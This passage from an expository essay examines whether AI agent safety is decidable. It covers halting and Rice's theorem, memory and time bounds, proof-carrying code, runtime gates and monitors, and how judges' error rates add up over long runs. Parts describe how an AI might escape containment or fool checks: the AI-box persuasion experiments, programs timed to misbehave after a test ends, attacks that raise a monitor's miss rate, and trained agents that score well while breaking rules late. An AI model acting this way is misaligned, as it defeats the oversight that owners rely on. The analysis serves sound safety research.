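*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, similarly argues that developers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, work correctly. The reply concludes that the theorem doesn't rule out practical safety work. This is correct, and later work on busy beavers supports it.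 Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 five-state machines for which nobody had been able to settle whether they halt, and bbchallenge has since settled the question for every five-state machine.

Some of the other arguments in CSER's reply are weaker. CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. But a search through all six-state machines turned up Antihydra and other machines whose outcomes are very hard to determine, though nobody has shown that determining them is impossible. CSER also suggests designing an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is possible, but a coding assistant that tests software has to run programs its developers have never seen. Limiting what those programs can do may be more practical for such an agent.

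Gumbau Mezquita extends the impossibility claim to agents that rewrite themselves, arguing that an algorithm can certify that an agent will remain safe only if the agent's behaviour has stopped changing. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether an arbitrary self-modification preserves safety. But an owner can restrict the modifications. If a fixed part of the agent's control blocks every deletion, the agent can rewrite everything in its store and keep changing its behaviour without ever deleting the file. Gumbau Mezquita treats this kind of protection as a loss of generality, though the agent can still compute every computable function.

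Fox criticizes the containment argument on different grounds. A machine might write a secret on its tape, erase it and produce a harmless output. Someone watching the tape could read the secret, so containment depends on how a machine works as well as on its output. This makes containment a syntactic trait, so Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is undecidable. Fox argues that intelligence is probably syntactic too, because nobody would call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. Any trait that includes a time limit is syntactic, since we can always make a machine slower without changing its output.

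This shows that Alfonseca and colleagues can't rely on Rice's theorem alone, but it gives little reason to expect these traits to be decidable. Whether a machine ever prints a 0 is also a question about how it works, and we have already seen that it is undecidable. Whether an agent always answers within a time limit isn't necessarily decidable either. Suppose the limit grows with the length of the request and leaves enough time for the agent to first simulate M for n steps on a request of length n. The agent then answers in time if M is still running and late if M has halted, so it meets the limit on every request exactly when M never halts.

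Fox nevertheless expects containment to be undecidable, partly because an AI might persuade people to release it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ran five experiments in which he played a confined AI in a text chat with a human gatekeeper, and in three of them he persuaded the gatekeeper to release him. These results are a reason to worry about an agent that can only send messages, since it can ask a person to delete a file even if its own "delete" action is blocked. But the experiments tested human gatekeepers, so they are not evidence about whether an algorithm can decide containment.

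## Does a limit on memory or time remove the problem?

Every real computer has a finite memory, and questions about finite machines are decidable, so in principle the last two sections don't apply to any real agent. An algorithm can determine whether an agent will ever halt or delete a file, but it must be given the agent's memory limit before it starts, and it may take longer than anyone can wait.

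### Waiting for a repeat

By the same count as for the three-cell notebook in the first section, an agent with |Q| control states and n memory cells, each of which can hold |Γ| different symbols, has this many configurations:

K = |Q| × n × |Γ|ⁿ

If the agent receives only "tick", a checker can run it for K steps, as MIT's *18.404/6.5400 Recitation 5* does with linear bounded automata. An agent still running after K steps has repeated a configuration and will loop forever, so if it hasn't deleted the file by then, it never will.

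The checker can often stop much earlier by running two copies of the agent, one twice as fast as the other. If the agent loops, the fast copy eventually catches up with the slow one, and their configurations match. If the agent only moves back and forth between two cells, the checker detects the loop within a few steps.

If we can't predict the agent's observations, the checker has to consider every possible one. *Savitch’s Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness* (Bun, 2023) defines a configuration graph, with a point for each configuration and an arrow for each possible step. The checker can search this graph for a path that leads to a deletion. The graph is finite, so the search always ends.

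Pérez-Acle used graph algorithms to classify all 2,744 three-state machines of a simple kind. Of these, 1,850 never perform the forbidden action, 1,452 never leak their secret, and 392 answer every request.

K is impractically large even for a small memory. With ten control states and 100 binary cells, K is 10 × 100 × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³³. At a billion steps per second, K steps would take about 40 quadrillion years. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so it has about 10^2466 possible contents. Minsky calculated in 1967 that the number of states of a machine with a million two-state parts has about 300,000 digits. He suspected that arguments based mainly on finiteness might not mean very much.

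Some agents do run for that long before anything happens. Suppose an agent uses its 100 cells as a binary counter, repeatedly adds one, and deletes the file when the number no longer fits. It does so only after more than 10³⁰ steps. But anyone who reads this agent's table can see what it will do, so a large K shows only that waiting is slow, and a checker might still have a faster method.

### Is there a faster method for every agent?

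Complexity theory studies how much time and memory algorithms need. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can decide using memory polynomial in the length of the question, such as n² cells for a question of n symbols. A question is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and an algorithm can translate every other PSPACE question into it in polynomial time.

Lecture slides from Indiana University state that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a linear bounded automaton accepts a given input. It is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether an agent with a given memory limit ever reaches a given control state, if the problem description lists every memory cell, including the blank ones.

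First, the question is in PSPACE. The checker has to store only the agent's table, a copy of its current configuration and a counter that goes up to K. For the agent with 100 cells, the counter takes 110 bits. The checker may have to run for 10³³ steps, but it can reuse the same memory throughout.

Unpredictable observations don't change this, because the checker doesn't have to store the whole graph. To find out whether a path of at most 2ᵏ steps connects two configurations, it tries every configuration as the halfway point and checks each half the same way, reusing the memory from the first half for the second. For the agent with 100 cells, this takes about 110 levels of halving and a few kilobytes of memory, but it is extremely slow.

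Second, every PSPACE question can be translated into a question about such an agent. One example is whether a formula of the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, F(x, y, z)" is true, where each variable can be true or false. An algorithm can decide this using little memory by trying the values one after another. We give an agent this algorithm as its decision rule, put the formula in its memory with enough blank cells to run the algorithm, and have it delete the file if the formula is true. This translation is quick because it only writes out a table and some cells. A fast checker for agents would therefore give us a fast way to decide whether such formulas are true, and to answer every other question in PSPACE.

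A fast checker for agents with limited memory would be very surprising. Minea (2019), in *PSPACE-Completeness. Games*, places PSPACE above both P, the questions an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, and NP, those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. However, Goldberg, in *Space complexity*, notes that the exact relationship between these classes is unknown. Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different, so we can't rule out such a checker.

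### A time limit

No agent will ever take 10³³ steps, so an owner may not care what would happen after that many. At a billion steps per second, an agent that runs for ten years takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps. The owner could ask only whether the agent will delete the file within those ten years.

Theorem 3 of Pérez-Acle shows that all three requirements from the previous section become decidable if we judge programs only on their first T steps. The checker runs the program once to see whether it deletes the file, once for each of the secret's two values to compare what it publishes, and once for each of N given requests to see whether it answers them.

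However, a checker that is always right must spend about T steps on some short program. Given any checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that does the following:

1. It runs the checker on its own text, with the time limit T.
2. If the checker's verdict is "safe", it deletes the file. If the verdict is "unsafe", it stops without deleting anything.

This is the halting proof with a deadline added. If the checker gives its verdict early enough for the program to act on it before step T, the verdict is wrong. A checker that is always correct must therefore take too long for the program to act in time. The exact lower bound on the checker's running time depends on how efficiently one program can run another. On an ordinary model of a computer with random access to its memory, the bound is T divided by a constant.

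The program is short because it contains only the checker, a few instructions and the number T, and even 3 × 10¹⁷ has only 59 digits in binary. This result is stronger than the one about memory because it doesn't need the assumption that P and PSPACE are different to prove that no fast method exists.

The alternative to checking a program in advance is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the deletion if the program attempts it, which also takes about T steps. Pérez-Acle concludes that, in the worst case, an always-correct check is at most a constant factor faster than a sandbox. A checker that is faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer. The result does not cover average running times, and a checker can quickly approve a program that contains no instruction for deleting files.

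Someone could also supply evidence with each program to save the checker work. If a program deletes the file at step 10¹², the obvious evidence is the number 10¹², but confirming it takes 10¹² steps. Pérez-Acle points out that if every safe and every unsafe program had short evidence that was quick to check, every question decidable in exponential time would be in NP. Whether all such questions are in NP is an open problem.

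### How much memory does a checker need?

Pérez-Acle also applies the theorem to programs with m bits of memory. Such a program has at most 2ᵐ configurations, so if it hasn't deleted the file within 2ᵐ steps, it never will. Pérez-Acle argues that checking a machine with m bits can take on the order of 2ᵐ steps.

The theorem proves the lower bound for programs with a time limit of 2ᵐ, but not for programs with m bits of memory. The program that defeats the checker is about m bits long, but it also has to run the checker, which may use far more than m bits of memory. Proving the bound for programs with m bits of memory would also prove that P and PSPACE are different.

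A second corollary, about the checker's own memory, doesn't have this gap. Suppose a checker is right about every program that uses at most m bits. If the checker needed noticeably fewer than m bits, a program could run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicted, all within m bits, and the checker would be wrong about it. The checker must therefore use at least m bits, minus an amount proportional to the length of its own program. This bound is close to the best possible, since waiting for a repeat takes about 2m bits, half for the copy of the program's memory and half for the counter. A laptop therefore can't run an always-correct checker for programs that use much more memory than the laptop has.

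### Eight checkers and the programs written against them

In a simulation, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers with time limits that doubled from 8 to 1,024 steps. At each limit, each checker had to judge the program built to defeat it.

| Checker's method | Correct verdicts out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Simulate the program for all T steps | 8 |
| Simulate it for T/2 steps | 0 |
| Simulate it for √T steps | 0 |
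| Search its text for the forbidden action | 0 |
| Always answer "safe" | 0 |
| Always answer "unsafe" | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0 |
| Judge by the program's length | 0 |

Only full simulation was always right, and it took T + 1 steps. It was also right about all 40 ordinary programs in a separate test. The coin-flipping checker got no verdicts right, although about half might be expected. This is probably because the experiments used fixed random seeds, so the program could reproduce each flip before acting.

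The simulation illustrates the proof but doesn't show how often a checker would encounter such a program in practice. The eight checkers also had no option to return "unknown", which many practical checkers use to avoid mistakes.

Even when the checker succeeds, its verdict covers only the first T steps. Against the checker that simulates T/2 steps, the program performs the forbidden action at step T/2 + 3. With T = 1,024, that is step 515, well within the limit. Against the checker that simulates all T steps, the program doesn't get the verdict until just after step T. The checker correctly finds that the program does nothing wrong in its first 1,024 steps, but if nobody stops the program at that point, it should perform the forbidden action at about step 1,027.

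### "Not within T steps" and "never"

A test that runs for T steps can be wrong about what happens later, whatever T is. Pérez-Acle gives a simple program for each requirement. In the table, d and m are numbers we can choose after learning how the test works.

| Requirement | Program | Result of the test | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete the file | Counts down from d and deletes the file at step 2d + 3 | Complies | Violates |
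| Keep the secret | Publishes the same value at step 3 or step 2d + 5, depending on the secret | Violates | Complies |
| Answer every request | Answers every request except number m | Complies | Violates |

If the test runs for a million steps, d = 500,000 is large enough to make its result misleading in the first two cases. In the third case, m can be any request that the test leaves out.

A longer test would catch each of these programs, but some errors remain however long the test runs. Suppose a program publishes an endless list of zeros, one every two steps if its secret is 0 and one every three steps if its secret is 1. A reader without a clock learns nothing about the secret, because the complete list is the same in both cases. A test that stops after 12 steps, however, finds six zeros in one case and four in the other. The counts differ at every step from the fourth on, so any test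 that runs for at least four steps wrongly reports a leak.

Short tests can still be useful. The tests that the Goldbach agent passed caught a similar program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million. That program broke the rule at step 1,001.

If the owner does stop the agent after T steps, the answer "not within T steps" is all the owner needs. But the timeout has to apply to the whole run. A coding assistant limited to one hour per session can carry on the same computation for years if it starts each session with the notes from the last one, and a check of one session doesn't cover the next.

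### A limit known in advance

Likewise, a memory limit helps a checker only if the checker knows a specific bound. A Turing machine that halts uses only finitely many cells, so knowing only that an agent's memory is finite in each run doesn't help.

Without a memory limit, the checker could start by guessing that the agent needs 100 cells. It runs the agent until the agent halts, repeats a configuration or needs another cell. If the agent halts or repeats a configuration, the checker has its answer. If the agent needs another cell, the checker doubles its guess and continues. If the agent keeps needing more memory, the checker never finishes.

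No algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether some finite memory limit is enough for it. For any Turing machine M, we can build an agent that simulates M and keeps a count of the steps in its memory. If M runs forever, the count eventually outgrows any limit. If M halts, the agent needs only finitely many memory cells, so some limit is enough. An algorithm that could determine whether such a limit exists for any given agent would therefore solve the halting problem.

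Many real agents can extend their memory. If an agent's cloud storage expands automatically, the amount of data it holds is always finite, but a checker can't treat today's amount as a limit. Koohestani and colleagues therefore require a finite-state agent to have a mechanism that enforces a limit on everything it can remember. The mechanism has to cover every place where the agent can leave information for itself, so a disk quota isn't enough if the agent can also send itself emails. The robot in the corridor similarly needed no memory of its own because it could store information by moving two stones.

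Knowing that every run ends doesn't help either, unless we also know a limit on how long runs take. Pérez-Acle considers a program that, on input n, simulates M for n steps and answers 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always finishes. But its answers are all 0 exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every M whether they are all 0.

Limiting a program's length is also different from limiting its memory. The undecided six-state machines, for example, have small transition tables, but their tapes can grow. For each k, some finite table correctly classifies all programs of at most k bits as safe or unsafe, but Pérez-Acle points out that no algorithm can produce this table for every k. If one could, we could check any program by generating the table for its length and looking the program up.

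### Every finite computer at once

A June 2026 paper is the source of the previous section's argument that an algorithm can certify only agents that have stopped changing. The paper also responds to the objection that real computers are finite. It accepts that we can check an agent on one fixed finite computer, but argues that finiteness does not avoid undecidability, because no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds on *all* finite computers.

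The argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations between them. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in at least one finite structure. So no algorithm can decide which sentences are true in every finite structure, because a sentence is true in all of them exactly when its negation is true in none.

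The proof turns a Turing machine M into a sentence that describes a complete halting run. The objects represent both moments in time and tape positions, and the relations specify which symbol is in each cell at each moment and where the head is. In the earlier example of adding one to 1011, four objects would be enough, because the run has four configurations and uses four cells. The sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts, and the record of the halting run is one such structure.

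Without using formal logic, we can get the same result for agents. Take the agent from the previous section that deletes the file if M halts, and have it stop harmlessly if it runs out of memory. It is then safe on every finite computer exactly when M never halts. Deciding whether an agent is safe with every finite amount of memory is therefore as hard as deciding whether it is safe with memory that can always grow.

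The argument no longer applies once we fix a bound. For a given list of relations, there are only finitely many different structures with at most n objects, and an algorithm can check a sentence in each of them. With a single relation between pairs of objects, ten objects allow 2¹⁰⁰ structures, because the relation may or may not hold for each of the 100 ordered pairs. That number is enormous but finite, so the question is decidable. The paper replies that a certificate for one size of computer doesn't carry over to others. This is true, but an owner with one computer needs a certificate only for that computer, and can repeat the check before adding memory.

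The remaining problem is running time, which the paper overstates. It claims that if P and PSPACE are different, some properties of a fixed finite structure have no sub-exponential checking method, meaning one whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. But a difference between P and PSPACE would rule out only polynomial-time methods. It would not rule out a method that takes about n^(log n) steps, which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than an exponential search. For n = 100, with logarithms to base 2, that method would take about 2 × 10¹³ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2ⁿ.

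## What can still be guaranteed about an agent's behaviour?

Undecidability rules out a checker that is always right, always answers and covers every agent. A checker can have any two of these properties, so an owner has to choose which one to give up.

| Given up | Method | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Covering every agent | Build agents only from parts with proven properties | A guarantee for every agent built this way |
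| Always answering | Admit an agent only with a proof that it is safe | A guarantee for every admitted agent, though some safe agents never get in |
| Always being right | Run a test of fixed length | An answer about any agent, which may be wrong |

The owner can also stop trying to predict the agent, and instead block forbidden actions when the agent attempts them.

Gumbau Mezquita describes a similar choice between infallible, complete and tractable checking, and regards every practical method as giving something up. How much that matters depends on what the owner needs. Someone who wants one safe booking assistant loses little if the checker rejects a million other safe programs.

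### Building agents from proven parts

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes designing agents to be safe instead of checking arbitrary ones. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) expands the argument. The method starts with a finite set of parts that have been proved safe and a finite set of ways to combine them that preserve safety. By induction, everything assembled this way is safe.

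For example, if neither of two programs ever deletes a file, running one after the other won't delete a file either. This doesn't hold for every rule, since two programs that each send at most one email can send two between them.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a finite design that always halts makes safety decidable only for one fixed system at a time. This is a fair objection to checking safety by trying every case, but a proof about parts and how they combine covers infinitely many systems at once.

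The main example in both versions is a neural network that does a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations on each input. It always halts, and so does any finite stack of such networks. If the input has L bits, we can decide whether the network satisfies a rule by testing all 2ᴸ inputs, though for L = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ of them. Melo and colleagues consider a filter more practical. A judge program checks each output, and the filter replaces any output that breaks the rule with one the judge accepts. The whole system then satisfies the rule whatever the network computes, provided that someone can write the judge.

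An agent calls such a network repeatedly, and this loop may never end. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Without it, they argue, the judge might never receive an output to examine, and alignment would become undecidable. An endless loop isn't a problem for a simple prohibition, because an agent that is still computing hasn't yet got any output through the filter. The counter matters if the owner also needs an answer.

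Melo and colleagues also claim that once halting is decidable, other properties are too. This is true with a fixed counter, because the agent can then read only finitely many observations and so has finitely many possible runs. It isn't true of every agent that always halts. The previous section described a program that simulates M for n steps and always finishes, although no algorithm can decide for every M whether the program ever answers 1. The limit must also be small enough to be useful. They suggest 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, but at a billion steps per second, 2⁸⁰ steps take about 38 million years.

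The journal version adds a formula for penalising agents that run too long. The agent's utility is R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time until it exceeds every possible reward. Melo and colleagues say that this guarantees halting, but it is weaker than the counter, which stops the agent whatever it computes. The penalty stops only an agent that maximises this utility, and whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers specified is the problem their paper set out to address. They acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not make the agent aligned.

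### Checking a simplified model

A developer can check a simplified model of an existing agent. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani and colleagues sort the agent's possibly infinite set of configurations into a finite number of groups called abstract states. The model can step from one group to another if some configuration in the first can lead to some configuration in the second. Every run of the agent therefore has a matching run in the model, so if the model can't reach a forbidden state, neither can the agent.

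One example from the literature is an agent that books flights. Suppose it writes a note each time the user confirms a purchase, crosses out a note each time it books, and books only if it has an unused note. We can sort its configurations into "no unused notes" and "some unused notes". The agent starts with no unused notes, can't book in that state, and can leave it only when the user confirms. This proves that the agent never books before the first confirmation, however many notes it accumulates.

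Now suppose the rule is that bookings must never outnumber confirmations. The agent obeys this rule too, but we can't prove it from the model. After one confirmation and one booking, the real agent has no notes left. In the model, a booking from "some" can lead to "none" or back to "some", because there might have been several notes. The model therefore allows two bookings after a single confirmation.

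The developer can try to replay this run on the real agent, find that it is impossible, and split "some" into "one" and "two or more". A method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates this cycle. Here the cycle never ends, because a model that counts exactly up to k − 1 notes and groups the rest together can still book too often after k confirmations. A model with one counter would be exact, and reachability would still be decidable.

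Pérez-Acle proves that any computable simplification of this kind must leave some groups of programs without a verdict or misjudge some programs. A simplification can give exact verdicts only if it never puts a safe program and an unsafe one in the same group. If an algorithm could compute each program's group and look up that group's verdict, it would decide safety for every program, which is impossible in a Turing-complete language.

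### A proof with each program

With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a formal proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient only has to run a proof checker. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is a mechanical pass over a finite text. The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier, which may be an AI system, but does need to trust the checker and carefully read the statement it verifies. The misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in an earlier section showed why careful reading is necessary.

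The Linux kernel has a similar safeguard for eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into the running kernel, where a mistake could crash the whole computer. These programs come without proofs, so a verifier in the kernel must check their safety itself. It follows the possible paths through the program, tracks the range of values each variable could have, and rejects the program unless it can show that every memory access is within bounds. If a program reads entry i of a ten-entry table without checking i first, the verifier may reject it even if i never exceeds three, because it can't always prove that i stays within bounds.

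Both methods turn away some safe programs. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 4 states when an owner can accept this. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the set of programs that the owner is obliged to admit. The owner needs a set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always answers and meets both requirements exists exactly when some decidable set A contains O and is contained in P. If the gatekeeper may leave a program waiting forever, A need only be recognizable. A may include or exclude safe programs outside O, since the owner does not have to admit them.

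For instance, the only programs an owner must admit might be those that load a number and return it. These two-instruction programs are all safe, and the gatekeeper can recognize them by reading them. If the owner must admit every safe program, then O = P, and the gatekeeper has to decide or recognize safety itself. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider had already proved in 2006 that checking programs in advance can enforce exactly the decidable policies, and the theorem agrees with their result when O = P.

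Allowing a gatekeeper to reject some safe programs doesn't always make its task easier. Suppose every program comes in an urgent and an ordinary version that do the same thing. The gatekeeper must admit every safe urgent program and reject every unsafe program, but it may admit or reject safe ordinary ones. Although half of the safe programs are now optional, a gatekeeper that could recognize the safe urgent programs could recognize any safe program by checking its urgent version.

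A very simple list can also exclude a large share of safe programs. Pérez-Acle tried admitting only machines whose tables don't contain the forbidden action. This admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Machines this small can be checked exactly, so the other safe machines were excluded because the list is crude, not because of undecidability.

### The safe program that a checker misses

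A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe program. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound checker misses infinitely many safe programs and shows how to construct one. This program, q, searches for evidence of its own safety that the checker would accept, and deletes the file if it finds any. A sound checker can't accept such evidence, because q would then delete the file and be unsafe. The search therefore never ends, so q is safe but is never approved.

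The missed program, q, consists of the checker's own code plus a fixed number of instructions, so it is about as long as the checker when the checker is long enough. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the additional code took 938 to 949 characters. A checker would have to be much longer than these four for q to be close to it in length.

We know that q is safe because we know that the checker is sound. If we add q to the checker as a special case, the new checker will have its own q, as with the agent G. This needn't trouble an owner much, because q does nothing useful and anyone who wanted approval for a useful program could leave out the search.

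In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims a similar limit for individual outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a million zeros and almost certainly high for a million random digits. In Hasan's paper, x records one input, the system's output and the policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy.

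Hasan proves that for large enough n, a sound theory whose proofs an algorithm can list can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If it could, a program could search the theory's proofs for such a statement and print x. That program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to specify n, so K(x) would be less than n, contradicting the statement.

If an algorithm can test whether a single output complies with a policy, a record of the test is a proof of compliance, however complex the output. For example, if replies must contain only digits, a checker can confirm that a million random digits comply by reading them. Hasan concludes that no fixed checker can certify every compliant output above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow. The difficulty lies in proving that an output is complex, K(x) > n, and it may be easy to prove only that it complies, P(x). Hasan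 also recommends attaching a proof to each output, but if the conclusion were right, the difficult cases would have no proof to attach.

Pérez-Acle's limit is sounder because it concerns everything a program will ever do, which no finite test can cover.

### Blocking actions during the run

A monitor can let the Goldbach agent run and block any attempt to delete the file. The monitor only has to recognize that the next action is a deletion, so the owner doesn't need to solve Goldbach's conjecture to find out whether the agent will ever attempt one.

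However, *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) cites Fred Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor able to watch and stop a run can enforce only safety properties. A violation of any other requirement may never show in the monitor's finite trace. For example, if an agent never answers a request, no finite trace proves a violation, and stopping the agent wouldn't produce an answer.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider added a computability condition. As Pérez-Acle summarises it, a monitor can enforce a policy only if its violations are recognizable. The policy "never delete the file" meets this condition, although no algorithm can decide in advance which agents obey it.

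Tool-using agents add a difficulty because some of their actions, such as emails and payments, can't be taken back once sent. Suppose an agent must never publish the number i if the i-th Turing machine halts on a blank tape. Violations are recognizable, since we can run the machine and wait for it to halt. But a gate that had to decide correctly whether each number is allowed before it is published would need to solve the halting problem.

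Ray's gate must prevent every violation and never interfere with a compliant run, so it requires more than recognizable violations. Such a gate exists for a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and an algorithm can decide whether each finite trace is still acceptable.

Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. One rule caps the total it can pay any one recipient in a day. If the cap is $100, the gate allows payments of $60 and $30, blocks one of $20 because the total would be $110, and then allows one of $10. A filter that checked each payment separately would miss the violation, because every payment is below the cap. Another rule forbids sending anything after the user revokes access, and one bit of memory is enough to enforce it.

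A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton, a monitor that can hold actions and release them later, could hold each payment until its confirmation arrives. Ray proves that a gate can't enforce this rule if it must allow or block each payment immediately. The confirmation may never come if the gate allows the payment, but blocking the payment may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have come.

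Ray assumes that blocking an action never breaks a rule. This is reasonable for emails and payments, but not for a rule such as "brake within one second of seeing an obstacle". That rule is a safety property, because a finite trace can show a violation, but blocking actions won't make a car brake. If the rules are pure prohibitions, a gate that blocks every action satisfies them all, but the agent can't do anything useful.

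It can be hard to tell whether the gate's rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can determine this for all rules that use two counters with zero tests, since such rules can simulate any Turing machine. The question is decidable with a polynomial amount of memory for payment caps and revocation, where the counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers.

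### No way round the gate

A gate works only if every action passes through it. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) presents a programming language that enforces this. Its programs can compute any computable function, but to act they must produce an "intent", a finite description of a proposed action, which the system allows, denies or holds for outside approval. The policy it applies may use only tests that always finish, so the system can always reach a decision.

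Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the policy checks a piece of data instead of predicting what a program will do. McCann used the proof checker Rocq to show that, in a formal model of the language, no action takes place unless the policy has allowed it. The evidence that the actual software matches the specification is that more than 70,000 random tests found no disagreement. The guarantee also doesn't cover the effects of an approved action. If the policy allows an intent to run a downloaded script, the script might delete the file.

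### Rules that need a judgement

A gate can add up payments exactly, but it may have to guess whether an email contains personal information. Ray models such a test as a judge with two error rates: the share of violations it misses and the share of compliant actions it blocks. The information available about an action limits how good the trade-off between the two can be, and combining several judges doesn't improve on that limit unless they add new information.

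Even a judge with a low error rate can let a violation through over a long run. If it misses each violation independently with probability 1%, and an agent attempts 100 violations, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping the miss rate below δ/H is enough to keep this chance below δ over H steps. For a 5% risk over 100 steps, that is one miss in 2,000 violations. Ray shows how to set the judge's threshold from past violations so that the average risk stays within δ, though sometimes the only threshold that achieves this blocks everything.

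This guarantee assumes that future violations will resemble past ones. An attacker can undermine it by changing the text the judge sees. If such changes can raise the judge's miss rate by up to η, Ray's bound on the risk rises from δ to δ + Hη, where H is the number of steps. With 100 steps and an η of 1%, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate. When the gate blocks their first action, one stops safely and the other attempts a new violation. No amount of data collected without the gate can distinguish them.

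### Are typical programs easy to check?

Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of these broke the rule within the first few steps. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

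These figures leave out programs whose safety Pérez-Acle couldn't determine. Those programs neither stopped nor settled into a pattern the analysis could recognize, so some of them could still commit a violation very late in their run.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that a fast algorithm can decide halting for almost all Turing machines whose tape has a left end, where the head starts. If the head tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off and the run ends without counting as halted. The share of these machines that the algorithm can decide approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

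To see why, we can fill in a random machine's table only as the machine needs it. Whenever the machine enters a new state, it is equally likely to move left or right, so the head follows a random walk. The head falls off the tape at the first step with probability 1/2, within three steps with probability 5/8, and eventually with probability 1. A machine with many states will probably fall off before it uses any state twice. The algorithm therefore runs an n-state machine for up to n steps and gives an answer if the machine halts or falls off before repeating a state.

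Almost all of these machines are easy to judge because they do almost nothing. The algorithm can't even judge the machine that adds one to 1011, because that machine uses the state "carry" three times. The proof fails for a tape that is endless in both directions, because the head can't fall off. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) listed that case as open in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*. For any model with such a tape, Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that about 13.5% of large machines are easy to judge, because their tables contain no instruction to halt.

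In other languages, the share of difficult programs does not approach zero as programs get longer. Bienvenu and colleagues describe one in which a program consists of instructions, coded so that their end is recognizable, followed by arbitrary data. For any checker, we can write instructions that run it on the whole program, including the data, and then do the opposite of what it predicts. If these instructions take k bits, one in every 2ᵏ programs of each length from k bits upwards begins with them. The checker gives a wrong answer or no answer for all of these programs, whose share may be tiny but is the same at each of those lengths.

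We can't infer much from either the random sample or the theorem about a program that someone has chosen. An adversary who knows how long a test lasts can submit the countdown program from the previous section, set to delete the file after the test ends. The adversary needs only one such program, so it doesn't help that they are rare in a random sample.

Training doesn't pick agents at random either, because it favours those that score well. Suppose ten out of a million possible agents delete a file, but only after the test has ended. A random choice would pick one of them once in 100,000 times. But if those ten also get the highest scores, perhaps because they save time by skipping a backup, choosing the best scorer will pick one of them every time. Pérez-Acle notes that the error rates would differ for another distribution of programs. To estimate how often trained agents break a rule late,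 researchers would have to sample trained agents and watch them for longer than the training tests lasted.
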